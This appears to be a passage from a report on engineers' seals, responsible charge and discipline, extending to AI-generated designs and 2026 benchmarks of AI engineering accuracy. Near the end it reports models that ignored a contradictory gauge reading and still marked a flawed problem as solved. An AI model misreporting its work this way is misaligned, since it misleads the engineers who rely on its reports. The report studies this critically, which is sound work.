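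The city returned the plans twice with comments. The firm's owner resigned from the project and refunded $2,300, and the homeowner turned to Hakhamaneshi as engineer of record. According to the accusation, he failed to take responsibility, so the homeowner complained. The board charged him with incompetence and with helping an unlicensed person practise. It called the drawings "amateurish in appearance" and alleged that he had not adequately supervised the firm's owner, had left out important parts of the structural design, and had shown no evidence of examining the site before preparing the calculations.

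In the California Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists' *Stipulated Settlement and Disciplinary Order* (2024), he accepted that the board could establish a factual basis for the charges and gave up his right to contest them. The board stayed the revocation of his licence and put him on probation for 35 months. He had to pay $7,500 in costs, pass the state's examination on engineering law, and take an ethics course and a college course in civil engineering. California had already fined him $2,000 in June 2022 for contract deficiencies and helping unlicensed practice, less than three months before he signed the Minnesota plans.

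One case cannot show how often solar engineers make such mistakes, and the Minnesota order does not give the number of plans he had sealed. But he explained the method as if it were normal for his firm. If he used it on every house, he would have had no reliable way of noticing when a roof differed from what he expected.

### New York City's certified plans

Since 1995, engineers and architects in New York City have been able to certify that their own plans comply with the building code and zoning rules, in which case the city skips its usual examination. The city created the program to reduce a backlog, according to Insurance Journal (2008). The city's Independent Budget Office estimated in 2008 that ending the program would require 69 more staff, at a cost of $7.5 million a year.

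The certifier must still satisfy New York's rules on sealing, by supervising the work or evaluating it in writing, and also takes over the examiner's job. The plans can be for anything from a minor alteration to a new building, so the certifier may have far more to check than a truss engineer. In its chapter of the Mayor's Management Report for the year to June 2025, the New York City Department of Buildings counted 104,939 certified jobs, down from 117,753 three years earlier. The figures don't show how many jobs each engineer certified.

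The city's main safeguard is to audit some of the plans afterwards. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings's Audit of Professionally Certified Building* (2011), a computer program chose 20 percent of certified applications at random, and licensed architects and engineers on the department's staff reviewed them. The reviewers concentrated on zoning, fire protection, exits, access for people with disabilities, and fees. They could look at other matters, but the list did not include structural calculations or evidence of who had prepared the plans. If they raised an objection, the applicant had 15 days to meet with them, and the city could revoke the permit if the problem remained.

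The results were poor for years. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Internal Audit Review of Professionally Certified Building Applications* (2003) found that 59 percent of the applications the city audited in fiscal year 2001 contained errors. The Comptroller's own staff found errors in 67 percent of a sample of 73. New buildings did badly too, according to the magazine Architectural Record, which reported how many of them drew notices of possible permit revocation. The table includes these figures and the latest ones:

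| Period | What the city checked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001 | Audited applications | 59% contained errors | New York City Comptroller |
| 2006 | 600 new-building permits | 41% drew notices of possible revocation | Architectural Record |
| 2007 | Audited new-building permits | 51% drew notices of possible revocation | Architectural Record |
| 2008 | 869 certified plans | 84% drew objections | Insurance Journal |
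| Fiscal 2010 | Audited applications | 20.1% drew revocation notices | New York City Comptroller |
| Fiscal 2021 | 23.3% of certified jobs, after approval | 6.4% of eligible audits failed | New York City Department of Buildings |
| Fiscal 2025 | 23.3% of certified jobs, after approval | 2.3% of eligible audits failed | New York City Department of Buildings |

In the first four months of fiscal 2026, the New York City Department of Buildings audited 23.9 percent of certified jobs after approval and failed 2.2 percent of eligible audits.

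The rows of the table measure different things, so the huge improvement they seem to show may not be real. An error is easier to find than a reason to revoke a permit. Figures for the same year can also disagree. The Real Deal's *Buildings Department audits plunge as agency closes loophole* (2022) reported that the city audited 1.6 percent of applications for compliance with the construction code in fiscal 2022, down from 13.4 percent three years earlier. Nearly half of those audits led to a notice threatening the signer's certification privileges. The Buildings Department's 2025 report gives an audit rate of 21.9 percent and a failure rate of 5.1 percent for fiscal 2022.

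The higher audit rate probably includes quicker or narrower reviews. In 2011 the Comptroller criticised the department for counting zoning reviews and special audits alongside random ones to report an audit rate of 24.4 percent, when it had completed only 5,543 of the 10,094 random audits it was supposed to do. According to its 2025 report, zoning and special audits continue, but "program audits" are on hold until the department's new filing system can handle them. A failure rate of 2.3 percent may therefore be weak evidence about fire protection or exits.

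The department reasonably attributes some of the fall in the failure rate to its new filing system, which rejects applications with certain sections blank and limits the choices for each type of project. This prevents some omissions that auditors used to find, and would reduce careless errors and some dishonest ones. The department's report also marks an increase in the failure rate as desirable, presumably because it wants auditors to choose the filings most likely to be bad. If so, a falling rate could mean either that plans have improved or that auditors are choosing filings less well.

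The audits have missed errors. In 2003, the Comptroller's sample included 25 applications that the city had already audited, and 14 of them had problems the city had not found. Audits have also started late. In 2011, 12 of 50 sampled audits started after the ten-day deadline, four of them 24 to 157 days late, and by then a contractor could have been building from the plans. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Buildings’ Controls over the Processing* (2016) found that the city was still doing just over half of the required audits. By then the department had replaced the 20 percent target with a "representative" sample based on risk, but it had not finished working out the risk factors.

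### Sanctions on repeat offenders

In 2003 New York City had no database linking audit results to the person who signed the plans, so it could not easily see who kept failing. It now audits groups of filings by the same person. Its Special Enforcement Team reviewed six to 15 filings for each engineer and architect in its summer 2025 summaries. The New York City Department of Buildings' *DOB Issues Monthly Enforcement Bulletin* (2025) describes one engineer who had nine filings with major faults, including kitchenettes with no window or mechanical ventilation. He had also filed some projects as a simpler type of alteration than they were, a mistake that the new filing system evidently did not prevent. He agreed to give up his certification privileges.

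Some people kept using privileges they had surrendered. After audits of 15 filings, the engineer Rafi Hamid surrendered two privileges in May 2022, including the right to carry out final inspections in place of a city inspector. He then signed off three dozen of those inspections. In August 2025 he accepted a two-year ban on all filings and the permanent loss of both privileges. The bulletin that reported his case also described an engineer who had signed off 30 inspections, and the New York City Department of Buildings had reported a case involving 40 that June. The department found all of these sign-offs by auditing people who had surrendered their privileges, but a filing system that checked each signer's status could have refused the forms at once.

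New York City's written rules are strict. The main ones are in the Department of Buildings' *Local Law 108/2019 Notification Regarding Sanctions for False or Non-Compliant Professionally-Certified Filings*. If a professional submits two certified applications within 12 months with errors that lead the city to revoke a permit, the commissioner must exclude, suspend or restrict that person after offering a hearing. An excluded professional can apply to return on probation after a year. One false or non-compliant certified filing during probation leads to permanent exclusion. The city may also exclude an engineer for submitting plans that he or she was required to prepare or supervise but did not, which amounts to a local penalty for plan stamping. The city must report its sanctions to the state education department, which oversees the licence.

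The best-known case is the architect Robert Scarano, who gave up his certification privileges in a 2006 settlement. In March 2010 New York City barred him from filing any document (New York City Department of Buildings, *Buildings Commissioner LiMandri and Investigation Commissioner Gill Hearn Announce Filing Ban*, 2010). In 2002 he had certified plans for a five-storey apartment building in Brooklyn without accurately showing a four-storey building he had also designed on the same lot. Together the two buildings were too large for the lot. In 2007 and 2008 he submitted amended plans that again misrepresented the building's compliance with zoning. For another property, he submitted misleading evidence that a utility pole no longer stood in the path of a driveway. A judge found that he had made the false statements knowingly.

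The findings covered three of the hundreds of buildings Scarano had designed over the previous decade, according to Brownstoner's *Scarano Barred by DOB*. The city did not need to show that the others were bad, but the ban still came eight years after the 2002 certification. Brownstoner's *Robert Scarano Still Banned, Perhaps Forever* reported that he later lost his final appeal, though other architects at his firm could still file plans. The false plans were Scarano's own designs, so his offence was not plan stamping.

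A city ban applies only in that city. CityLand's *False Filings Result in Permanent Ban* reports that the commissioner went beyond the judge's recommendation in 2017 and permanently barred Scott Schnall, reasoning that Schnall could still file elsewhere. Action against the licence itself can be milder. *Engineering Ethics in Practice* (Ellis, 2025), an article for a company that sells courses to engineers, describes a 2024 state case in which an engineer received a six-month suspension, two years' probation and a $2,500 fine for 31 inspection forms with material errors.

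### Which safeguards work at volume

| | Roof trusses | Hakhamaneshi's solar plans | New York certified plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the design | Factory technician, using software | Engineer's firm, from the contractor's photographs | Certifier, or staff under supervision |
| What the engineer answers for | One component under stated loads | Panels and the existing roof | Everything in the filing, up to a whole building |
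| Who else checks the design | The building's designer | An engineer the owner hired after the leak | The filing system, and city auditors for some jobs |
| Who checks the finished work | Factory inspectors and local building inspectors | The same hired engineer | City inspectors, or a professional in their place |

A narrow scope probably helps most. A truss engineer starts from written loads and dimensions, and someone else is responsible for whether those suit the building. The certifier of a new building has to get zoning, exits, ventilation and much else right in one filing. In New York, audits of new buildings in 2006 and 2007 led to revocation notices at least twice as often as audits of all certified work in fiscal 2010. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the city was not doing full audits of new buildings in Brooklyn and Queens in 2010.

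Software is good at checks that depend only on what someone has entered. A simple program would have flagged Hakhamaneshi's setback, because it could calculate that the panels covered 64 percent of the roof. But it would have accepted the word "trusses" and calculated the strength of the wrong kind of roof, and the neat result might have made the mistake harder to spot. An engineer who relies on software needs independent evidence for the inputs, such as a photograph of a tape measure against a rafter.

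Truss inspection tests whether the factory followed the drawing. Solar designs are more likely to go wrong because of the existing roof, so an inspection before the engineer seals the plans would be more useful than one after the panels are up. The case for truss sealing rests on how well the safeguards fit the likely mistakes, which is weaker evidence than a measured failure rate would be.

Random audits should work better against engineers who seal a lot of plans, since each filing gives the city another chance to catch them. But that chance is smaller than the audit rate suggests. Suppose an engineer certifies 100 plans a year, ten of them bad enough to lose a permit, and the city audits 23 percent at random. It would audit two or three of the bad ones. If its auditors missed half of the faults, they would catch about one, and the engineer would have roughly a one in three chance of reaching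 the two failures that trigger a mandatory sanction. Special audits improve the odds of catching the engineer only once the city has noticed them.

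## How responsible charge applies to AI-generated designs

Truss software takes the shape and loads that a technician enters and applies a method that engineers chose in advance. Generative AI systems, which produce text, drawings and calculations in response to written requests, can work from much less input. An engineer can describe a structure in one sentence and receive a design whose loads, materials and dimensions nobody specified. To seal that design, the engineer must still have been in responsible charge of it, and definitions of responsible charge mostly assume human designers.

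### An AI-drafted report and AI-drafted plans

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review (BER) considered AI-drafted engineering documents in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer had to prepare a report for a client on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site the engineer had observed for over a year. The client also needed plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The engineer was technically strong but not a confident writer, and the supervisor who used to check the drafts had retired. So the engineer used AI software to draft the report and an AI drafting tool, new to the market and to the engineer, to prepare the plans.

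The engineer checked the report against journal articles, searched the web to check that the phrasing was not copied, changed some of the wording and sealed it as a draft. The engineer gave the plans a cursory review and made a few adjustments for site conditions. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but was otherwise satisfied with it. In the plans, the client found misaligned dimensions and noticed that key safety features required by local regulations were missing. The engineer had not mentioned the AI in either document.

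The BER asked three questions and answered them as follows:

1. *Was it ethical to use AI for the report, given the thorough check?* Partly. The engineer was competent and verified the text, but had shared the client's private information without permission and left out necessary technical citations.
2. *Was it ethical to use AI for the plans, given only a high-level review?* Using the tool was not unethical in itself. Sealing the plans and giving them to the client without having kept responsible charge of the tool and its output was.
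3. *Did the engineer have to tell the client about the AI?* No, unless the contract required it, but engineers should consider telling clients when AI plays a significant part.

The objection about private information is weaker than it looks. The BER treated entering the client's data into open-source software as equivalent to making the data public. But open-source software is software whose code anyone may read and reuse, and an engineer can often run it on an office computer without sending the data anywhere. The objection would be sound for a public website that keeps what its users type.

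The BER's answer about the plans matters most for seals, but its reasoning there is hard to reconcile with its answer about the report. The BER quoted NSPE's definition to show that the engineer had lost responsible charge of the plans. Under that definition, reviewing finished documents without having been involved in the design is never enough. Read strictly, this means that no amount of checking could have given the engineer responsible charge of the plans. It also seems to rule out responsible charge of the report, because the software wrote the draft and the engineer reviewed it afterwards. Yet the BER found that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, citing the thorough review, the fact-checking and the edits.

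The main difference the BER relied on in its two findings was how well the engineer checked each document. For both, the engineer gathered the client's information, entered it into the software and adjusted the output. The engineer's work before using the software could also reconcile the findings, though the BER did not give this as a reason. The client thought that the report's data analysis needed minor edits and that its introduction was exceptionally polished, which suggests that the engineer wrote the analysis and the software wrote mainly the background. If so, the engineer was involved in the important part of the report from the start.

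In effect, the BER quoted a test of early involvement but applied a test of thorough review to the report. An engineer would be unwise to rely on thorough review alone for a structural design. State boards do not have to follow the BER, and it never decided whether a thorough review would have been enough for the plans. Its advice on what the engineer should have done suggests that it would not. It compared AI to an engineering intern, for whom the engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations and accepts the result only after understanding it. The engineer has to set those constraints before there is a design to review.

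The BER also relied on hindsight when it cited the errors in the plans as evidence that the review was inadequate. The review would have been just as cursory if the software had happened to include every safety feature. The Missouri court's reasoning in *Duncan* avoids this problem because it treated the engineers' approval of the design as the breach, whether or not anything collapsed.

The opinion is also inconsistent about disclosure. The BER had asked whether AI was a new tool or "something more." In its discussion, it wrote that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents, "warranting disclosure" under the part of NSPE's ethics code on giving credit for engineering work. In its conclusion, it found no duty to disclose and compared AI to other design software. Each position makes sense by itself, since engineers do not credit their spreadsheets but should credit a colleague who did much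 of the work.

### Two earlier cases about software

About 35 years earlier, the BER had approved of design software in Case 90-6, which concerned computer-assisted drafting and design (CADD). According to the passages that NSPE quotes in Case 24-2, the BER regarded simple drafting programs as merely an improvement on drawing by hand. It worried more about programs that also helped with design, because engineers might use them as "a crutch or substitute for judgement", and it named artificial intelligence as the next step. It concluded that engineers could ethically seal documents made with CADD if they had prepared the documents themselves or had directed and controlled the engineers who did.

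That conclusion applies only partly to AI. In Case 90-6, an engineer used the program and made the design decisions, so the BER could ask whether the person sealing the work had directed that engineer. A design generated from a one-sentence request may contain decisions that no engineer made, in which case the sealing engineer had nobody to direct.

Case 98-3 was about competence. An engineer received an advertisement for a CD-ROM that could supposedly specify, design and cost any construction project. The advertisement read, "Never designed a highway before? No problem." The engineer ordered the disc and began offering facilities design and construction services, despite having no experience in that field. The BER found this unethical and wrote that technology must never replace engineering judgement.

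In Case 24-2, the BER distinguished the environmental engineer from the buyer of the CD-ROM because the environmental engineer was qualified to do the work and had merely failed to check it. The two cases therefore set separate requirements, and an engineer may seal an AI-generated retaining wall design only if they have designed retaining walls before and have checked this one thoroughly.

Current AI systems can do far more than a CD-ROM from the 1990s, so a novice who used one today might get a perfectly good highway design. There is less reason to worry that the design will be bad, but if it is, the only engineer responsible for it might still not notice.

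### Which positions are binding?

Most of the binding rules on sealing AI-generated designs already applied to designs by people. Regulators have published a good deal about applying those rules to AI, but most of it is advice.

North Carolina's advice is the most specific. In *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the state's licensing board applies its binding rule on responsible charge to AI. Engineers should review the work both in progress and at the end, and should give the software only data they have verified. They should keep records of their inputs, how they assessed the tool and how they validated the results. The guidelines also require an engineer to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

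The board quotes its rule in support of several of these points, but not the last one. To discipline an engineer for being unable to reproduce a design, it would probably have to argue that the engineer lacked the "full professional knowledge" that the rule requires. The engineer only has to be able to reproduce the design, so one who can design a retaining wall by hand would meet the requirement without redoing every wall. AI could therefore save that engineer time but could not extend what the engineer is able to design.

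Requiring engineers to be able to reproduce a design could be too strict for some uses. A program might try thousands of shapes for a steel bracket and find one that no engineer would have thought of, yet an engineer might easily confirm that the bracket is strong enough. If "reproducing" includes finding the shape, the guidelines rule out a design that an engineer can check well.

After numerous questions from licensees, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors issued its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024). The opinion called AI a tool that engineers may use within their existing competence. It said they should check that its outputs are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted engineering principles, and find out how it uses and stores clients' data. The board concluded that existing law was adequate.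 It asked for "oversight and review" but did not explain whether the engineer had to be involved before the software finished. The opinion does not repeal the Texas rules on supervision, under which the board has disciplined people for sealing unsupervised work.

Florida's officials sound less sure that existing law is adequate. In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), the state board's executive director, wrote that Florida's regulatory framework was not built for changes such as AI, and asked whether an engineer could truly "review and approve" something an algorithm had produced. She did not answer, but stressed that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for engineering work. In the same newsletter, the chair invited licensees to suggest professional standards for the board's rules.

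NCEES (2025) reported in October that it had adopted a position statement on AI that year. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors attached the full text to a letter to licensees, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Under the statement, engineers must independently check AI outputs "before implementation" and should clearly document their methods, data sources and assumptions. Like California's regulation, the statement does not specify whether implementation means construction or the next stage of design. The board told licensees that it had not adopted the statement into law or rule. It also wrote that engineers nationally were noticeably increasing their use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses, but gave no figures.

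In its statement, NCEES urges the boards to write their own guidelines or rules. NCEES did not obviously take the subject further at its August 2026 annual meeting. The agenda in its *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions, none with a title that mentions AI. Many titles give only the number of the section to amend, so a motion could still have affected AI indirectly.

The association's newsletter has published opinions on the subject, which are not NCEES policy. The issue listed as NCEES's *December 2025 Licensure Exchange* (2025) included an enforcement column on the proper and ethical use of AI, written by Michael Sims, presumably the Texas board's enforcement director of that name. Six months later, in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, summarised his view that engineers may use AI if there are guardrails and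 they remain responsible. She recommended starting with scheduling, summaries and other administrative work before using AI on anything that needs a seal.

The American Society of Civil Engineers, a membership body, has a similarly general policy that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement (ASCE 2024). The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), the architects' counterpart to NCEES, issued a statement in November 2024. Building Enclosure reports that NCARB promised to work with its licensing board members towards "effective and reasonable regulation" of architectural practice.

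New Jersey's legislators may go further, though not necessarily on seals. *NJ Panel Advances Bill Creating AI Rules For Licensed Pros* (Woolston, May 2026) reported that a committee had advanced a bill to create a model policy on generative AI for licensed professionals across the state. The policy's effect on engineers would depend on whether the final law or their board requires them to follow it.

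Canadian regulators have given more detailed guidance. In Newfoundland and Labrador, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), in place since May, requires engineers to verify AI-generated designs independently and to keep records of the tool's version, its role and their checks. They must also tell clients, regulators or other stakeholders when AI materially influences a deliverable, which the BER's conclusion does not require. PEGNL, the provincial regulator, warns that failing to follow its guidelines "could lead to discipline". In British Columbia, Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2025), a practice advisory, gives design and modelling as examples of how engineers might use AI.

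A professional body can also bind its own members without a change in the law. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) published a standard on AI that was due to take effect for all its members and regulated firms on 9 March 2026, according to Sensors and Systems' *RICS releases first global standard for responsible use of AI in surveying* (2025). Connected World reports that the standard combines mandatory requirements with best practice. The standard does not govern American engineers' seals.

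The main positions on engineering compare like this:

| Position | Status | What the engineer must do with AI output | Telling the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina guidelines | Board guidance on a binding rule | Supervise work in progress, review the result and be able to reproduce it | Not mentioned |
| Texas advisory opinion | Board guidance on binding rules | Review it for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted principles | Not mentioned |
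| NCEES position statement | Advice to boards and licensees | Check it independently before implementation | Not mentioned |
| BER Case 24-2 | Ethics opinion | Keep responsible charge, though a thorough review was enough for the report | Recommended if AI plays a significant part |
| Newfoundland and Labrador guideline | Regulator's guideline, with possible discipline | Verify it independently | Required if AI materially influences the work |

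### One retaining wall, classified three ways

Suppose a homeowner needs an eight-foot concrete retaining wall to hold up the ground beneath a driveway. An engineer asks an AI system, in one sentence, to design an eight-foot concrete retaining wall with drawings and calculations. The result looks professional. The calculations show that the soil will neither tip the wall over nor slide it forward, and the arithmetic is correct. But the calculations assume that the ground behind the wall is dry and level, with nothing on top of it.

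The missing driveway would add substantially to the force on the wall. If the soil weighs 120 pounds per cubic foot and its sideways pressure is a third of its vertical pressure, a common textbook value for sand, it pushes on each foot of the wall's length with ½ × ⅓ × 120 × 8², or 1,280 pounds. Allowing 250 pounds per square foot for vehicles on the driveway adds ⅓ × 250 × 8, or about 667 pounds, which increases the force by about half. If the wall has no drainage and water fills the soil to the top, the force is about 2,600 pounds even without vehicles. A reviewer who only rechecked the calculations would confirm the 1,280 pounds and find nothing wrong.

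The engineer's duties before sealing the wall's design depend on whether the AI counts as a tool, a supervised junior or an outside designer.

#### The AI as a tool

Texas and NCEES both call AI a tool. On this view, the engineer is the wall's only designer and must have made every important decision about it. Before sealing, the engineer would need to find out what the soil is like, allow for the driveway, decide how water will drain and choose the type of wall. The AI system could then work out dimensions and reinforcement from those decisions, and the engineer would check the results independently.

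The engineer would also need to know the tool's limits. PEGNL expects engineers to test AI tools on problems with known answers and to see how the output responds to changes in the input. For the wall, the engineer could run the tool on several walls that he or she had already designed by hand, then add a driveway to one of them. If the footing and reinforcement stayed the same, the engineer would need to find out why before trusting the tool.

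If AI is a tool, the engineer who seals its design is responsible for it. Software cannot hold a licence or answer a board's questions, and the Newfoundland guideline does not allow engineers to blame software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings. An engineer who prompted the AI with a single sentence therefore cannot excuse the loads in the calculations by saying that the AI chose them. That engineer would also struggle to show responsible charge, because they did not decide the loads in any meaningful sense.

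The disadvantage of calling AI a tool is that engineers may check it as lightly as they check other tools. An engineer can reasonably trust an established structural analysis program to add up forces, because it applies a known method and gives the same answer each time. A generative system may produce two different walls from the same request, and its developer may not be able to identify the method behind either. Cornett similarly observed in NCEES's newsletter that a steak knife and a chainsaw are both cutting tools. Calling AI a tool establishes who is responsible for the wall, but not how closely that person has to check it.

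#### The AI as a supervised junior

The BER compares the AI system to an intern, which implies that the engineer should be involved earlier in the work. The engineer would start by giving the system the soil data, driveway load and drainage requirements, and asking for several types of wall. After choosing one, the engineer would check its overall dimensions before requesting the reinforcement design, question anything odd, and review the final drawings in some detail.

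An intern might take a week to design the wall, giving a supervisor several chances to check the work. An AI system can return a finished design in minutes, so the engineer has to create those chances by asking for it in stages. This would probably meet North Carolina's requirement for direction "throughout the development" of the work. The requests and replies, if saved, would also serve as dated records. The engineer would probably notice the missing driveway too, because they would have to settle the loads before the AI system drew anything.

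An AI system differs from a junior engineer in how well a supervisor can know its abilities. The rule text published in the Florida Administrative Register requires the engineer to know the technical abilities of the people doing the work. Over the years, a supervisor learns that a particular assistant forgets about drainage, and the assistant learns from being corrected. If the developer of an AI system replaces it with a new version, some of what the engineer had learned about it may no longer apply. An intern could also visit the site and notice the driveway without being told about it.

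Asking the AI system to explain its choices differs somewhat from asking an intern, because the system may produce a convincing reason for the width of the footing that has little to do with how it arrived at that width. The engineer can use the explanation as a starting point for further checks but not as evidence that the footing is wide enough.

Engineers can also fake supervision by prompt easily, even without meaning to. An engineer who approved each stage without reading it would have a long record of exchanges but no real control over the design. Cornett's slogan for investigators, "supervise your intern, monitor your AI," uses different verbs, which may reflect some of the differences between the two. The BER noted that AI cannot replicate the critical discussions, mentorship and professional development that come with responsible charge.

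#### The AI as an outside designer

The wall design generated from a one-sentence prompt is most like a mail-order house plan, because the engineer received finished documents that took no account of the site. The resemblance is even closer if the homeowner generated the design and brought it to an engineer for a seal.

The engineer would then need a lawful way to adopt someone else's work, and the options vary by state. The procedures for successor engineers and standard plans, and the *Bird* decision in Missouri, do not fit this wall because they all assume that the first designer was licensed. Hawaii's option of substantially redesigning or recalculating the documents might work.

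In New York, an engineer could thoroughly review the design of the homeowner's wall and prepare a written evaluation. But the state's rule does not authorise unlicensed practice, and it is unclear how that limit applies when a homeowner gets the design from an AI system. Officials might treat the design like a plan that an owner drew for their own building, which the state's guideline accepts.

If the engineer typed the request, the plans might count as the engineer's own work, and New York's rule would then not require an evaluation. An engineer who typed a one-sentence request for a wall design could have less paperwork than one who reviewed a carefully drawn plan from another state. The department could close this gap by requiring a written evaluation for any substantially AI-generated design, whoever made the request.

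Under Hawaii's approach, the engineer would have to go back to the site, calculate the loads from the soil, the driveway and the water, and check the wall against them. That check would reveal the 667 missing pounds. Under North Carolina's rule and NSPE's definition, even this might not be enough for the homeowner's wall, because the engineer did not direct its development. The engineer could solve this by treating the design as a suggestion and designing a new wall, perhaps with the same dimensions.

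#### Classifying the use instead of the software

The same AI system can fit any of these descriptions, depending on what the engineer does with it. An engineer who has decided the loads, materials and type of wall is using a tool. One who guides the design in stages is doing something close to supervising a junior engineer. One who receives a finished wall design is adopting outside work and has to rework it, if the state allows adoption at all. A board would therefore do better to ask who made each important decision, and when, than to settle on one classification for AI.

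A rule that depends on how the engineer used the software is harder to enforce than a ban or a blanket approval, because the board needs evidence of the engineer's decisions as well as the finished drawings. North Carolina's requirement to keep inputs and outputs provides some of that evidence.

### Complaints about AI-generated work

In NCEES's newsletter, Cornett suggested that investigators look beyond whether an engineer used AI and ask whether it was the right tool, used in the right way under appropriate oversight, and whether the engineer had accepted full responsibility for the output. For the retaining wall, an investigator could look for a soil report, the requests and replies, and a calculation that included the driveway, all dated before the seal.

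The complaints committee of PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, will consider evidence that includes the steps an engineer took to verify AI output and how openly they reported the role of AI. An engineer who built a custom model must be able to show where its data came from. The training data of a commercial AI assistant is usually secret, so PEGNL instead expects the engineer to have looked into the supplier and the tool's known limitations. It also expects more human review to make up for what the engineer cannot inspect.

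None of these regulators' documents cites a case in which a board disciplined an engineer for sealing AI-generated work, and neither does Cornett's article, which she wrote for complaint investigators. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because a published order may omit how the engineer obtained the design, as the Texas entry for Franquiz did.

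## Does the disciplinary record predict what will happen to seals on AI-generated designs?

The plan stamping cases that boards have published appear to concern designs made by people. Somebody who expects AI to produce many more such cases would probably argue from four premises:

1. AI gives each engineer more designs to seal.
2. An engineer has only so many working hours, so the time spent supervising each design falls.
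3. Penalties are small and clients pay for each seal, so some engineers stop supervising.
4. Licensing boards act mainly on complaints.

If all four are true, seals on unsupervised designs will probably become more common, and most will probably go unpunished until damage or a dispute exposes them. The disciplinary record covers penalties and complaints but not workload, so the claims about volume and supervision time depend on newer evidence, some of it from outside engineering.

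### Are engineers getting more designs to seal?

Blueprints AI, a startup in Santa Monica, claims that its software turns a rough sketch into permit-ready drawings within minutes. The software costs $3,200 to $8,500 a month, according to Under30CEO's *AI Blueprint Generator Startup Targets Permit-Ready Plans*, which relays an October 2026 report by TechCrunch. The company trained it on eight years of approved drawing sets from a co-founder's firm. The second version adds structural drawings, but the company doesn't plan to add structural engineering checks until the third, so for now someone else has to do them.

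In *FireDesign.ai Secures Landmark AI Patent* (2026), another company, also describing its own product, claims to turn floor plans into "fully validated, code-compliant" fire sprinkler designs in minutes, and says it exists because of a shortage of engineers.

Other sellers offer engineers' stamps. Architectural Designs' *Get your plans permit-ready* advertises stamped structural engineering for its ready-made house plans in all 50 states, in as little as three to four weeks. In the Fiverr listing *I will structural engineer permit drawing missouri texas california florida pe stamp*, a freelancer who claims to be a licensed engineer promises stamped plans and "No rejected permits." Fiverr tells buyers that it does not screen freelancers in that category and that they should discuss any preferences about AI tools.

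A homeowner could therefore buy an AI drawing from one seller and a stamp from another. These offers do not show that many people do so, that anyone sells the two together, or that the engineers who provide the stamps fail to supervise. An engineer who spends three weeks on a stock plan may be reworking it properly.

Al Dram, the co-founder of Blueprints AI, estimates that architects spend about four-fifths of their hours on drafting. He sells drafting software, so the estimate may be high. But if it is right, and software took over all the drafting, an architect could handle five times as many designs and give each one as much thought as before. If the same is true of engineers, they could seal up to five times as many designs without supervising each one less.

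### How accurate are AI designs?

Less supervision would do little harm if AI-generated designs were almost always right. Current systems read drawings very well, but they are much less reliable when one change to a design affects many other values.

*CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on real bridge and tunnel drawings. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 93 to 95 percent of questions about the drawings correctly, and its copies of single pages scored 91 out of 100 on average. In the 19 hardest tasks, the models had to redraw an existing sheet to fit a changed dimension. GPT-6 Astra got only 48 percent of the changed values right, and the best model got 49 percent.

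In one of these tasks, a reinforcing bar in a bridge support became longer, which affected several others. GPT-6 Astra got three kinds of bar right, calculated a fourth as 7,902 millimetres instead of 8,712, and left another unchanged, which made all the totals wrong. The sheet would still look complete and tidy to a reviewer. The test did not cover whether the structure would be safe, and 19 tasks is a small number, but engineers do the same kind of work when they adapt a standard plan to a new site.

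Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Building*, had AI systems design buildings to earthquake and wind codes. Their system used a conventional physics program to decide whether each design was acceptable. When a language model (an AI system that works in text) made that decision instead, 58 percent of the designs it accepted broke the code. The physics program had limits too. With one model, 91 percent of answers passed the checks available to the system, but only 36 percent also passed a rule on beam proportions and earthquake and wind simulations withheld from it. Many of the failures came from the beam rule, which that version did not enforce. The study used mostly smaller models, so the strongest ones might do better.

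Results on well-defined calculations are much better. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 52 standard mechanics problems and 30 they had written to be physically impossible, for example because a gauge reading contradicted the way the beam must bend. Four models solved all the standard problems, and three models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected all the impossible ones.

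Three other recent models failed to reject the flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still marked the original as solved. In eight, it had set aside the contradictory gauge reading. On a building site, that reading might be the only sign that the ground differs from the drawings, and an engineer who read only the word "solved" would not know that the model had ignored it.

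AI also does better when fixed-rule software checks it at every step. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (2026) reports that such a system produced designs that rivalled human-optimised ones, with an auditable record. The paper still leaves final approval to accountable human engineers.

### How well do people check finished work?

Engineers who see a design only when it is finished are likely to miss errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which scientists reviewing a manuscript found only a quarter to a third of the errors that the researchers had inserted, and training helped little. Calculations may be easier to check than a scientific argument, since the reviewer can redo them, but that takes time.

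Wrong suggestions from a machine can make reviewers perform worse than they would alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust them, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5 percent of the mammograms correctly, down from 82.3 percent, and inexperienced ones fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent.

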